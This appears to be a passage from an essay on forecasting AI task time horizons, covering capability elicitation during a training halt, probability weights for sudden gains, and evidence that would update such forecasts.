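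Elicitation might well speed up during a halt. Researchers who now build new models would work on it instead, their chips would be free to run longer searches for each answer, and a four-year programme to get the most out of a single model would become worthwhile. But some of the easiest gains depend on newer models. In the fine-tuning experiments with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the examples came from a stronger model, and in a halt the strongest models would eventually have no such source.

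*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes from the record of 2019 to 2025 that the time horizon grows in proportion to growth in computing power. If compute grows as slowly as OpenAI has projected, a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. Taken literally, this relationship implies that the horizon would stop growing if compute did. But compute grew throughout those years, so the record can't show what people would achieve with a fixed set of models and plenty of time.

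The effect of a halt depends as much on what it covers as on how much ability is hidden. A ban on new pretraining would still allow very large-scale reinforcement learning, and the horizon might keep growing at a large fraction of its old pace. A ban on all training would leave only prompts, scaffolds and computation per answer as ways to improve performance. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause in all AI research and development. That would also stop companies from working on elicitation, but their customers could keep experimenting with models already on sale.

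If research continued while training stopped, AI systems might do much of it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI that improves AI could make progress accelerate even with a fixed amount of compute, and thinks the recent evidence makes this moderately more likely. Many of the resulting ideas would need a new training run before anyone could use them, so they would accumulate during the halt and take effect together when it ended. This would be a real overhang, but in training methods, so a forecaster should expect a sudden jump after the halt and not during it.

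### Dividing the probability

If training continues as it is now, a forecaster can divide the next year into three cases and give each a weight. The weights below are judgments, and the table starts from a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months.

| Case | Weight | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| No gain beyond the trend | 60% | 403 hours |
| Extra twofold gain, spread over the year | 30% | 806 hours |
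| Extra fourfold gain, all at once | 10% | 1,613 hours |

The 10% is meant to be generous. METR's record since March 2023 contains at most one jump, the arrival of reasoning models. Counting it gives a rate of about 27% a year, but it may be partly an artefact of how METR measures difficulty, and a developer had to pay for new training to achieve it. No prompt or scaffold has quadrupled an existing model's horizon across METR's tasks. The jump to an eight-hour horizon that had seemed possible by August 2025 did not happen, and GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. A forecaster who had counted on the jump would have been eight months early, assuming the doubling time of about 135 days that ryan_greenblatt gives for 2025.

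On average, these weights add half a doubling, or 1.8 months, which is a small correction to a forecast whose doubling time is uncertain. The median case doesn't change. A company deciding when its safeguards must be ready should pay more attention to the 10% chance of having 7.2 fewer months to prepare them.

The most informative observation would be a large gain in an old model, because new training can't explain it. Suppose a method that nobody had designed for the test quadrupled a year-old model's horizon on several kinds of task. If this result were five times as likely when a sudden gain was coming as when it was not, the probability of a sudden gain should rise from 10% to about 36%. It should rise less if the method needed a thousand times the computation or worked only in puzzle games.

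New models give weaker evidence. A single model far above the trend, like Opus 4.6 with its very wide interval, should change the forecast little. If several models in a row are above the old line by the same factor on the same tasks, there has probably been a one-time gain, but if each is further above it than the last, the rate has changed. A fixed scenario can replace the line in this comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later data raised this to about 75%. A one-time gain would raise that figure briefly, while a lasting change in the rate would keep it high.

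Evaluators could also repeat the comparison between a simple scaffold and the best available one with each new model. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap in scores between the two for leading models fell from 29 points in 2024 to about 7 a year later, as happens when developers absorb elicitation gains into training. If the gap widened again on tests where scores are still well below the maximum, models would be accumulating ability that their default settings do not show, and forecasters should shift some weight from the first case to the other two.

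Failed attempts to unlock hidden planning ability should lower the estimated probability that it exists. Suppose several teams made serious efforts to improve a year-old model on open-ended work, and they had a 50% chance of finding a fourfold gain if one existed. Their failure would cut the probability of such a gain from 10% to about 5%.
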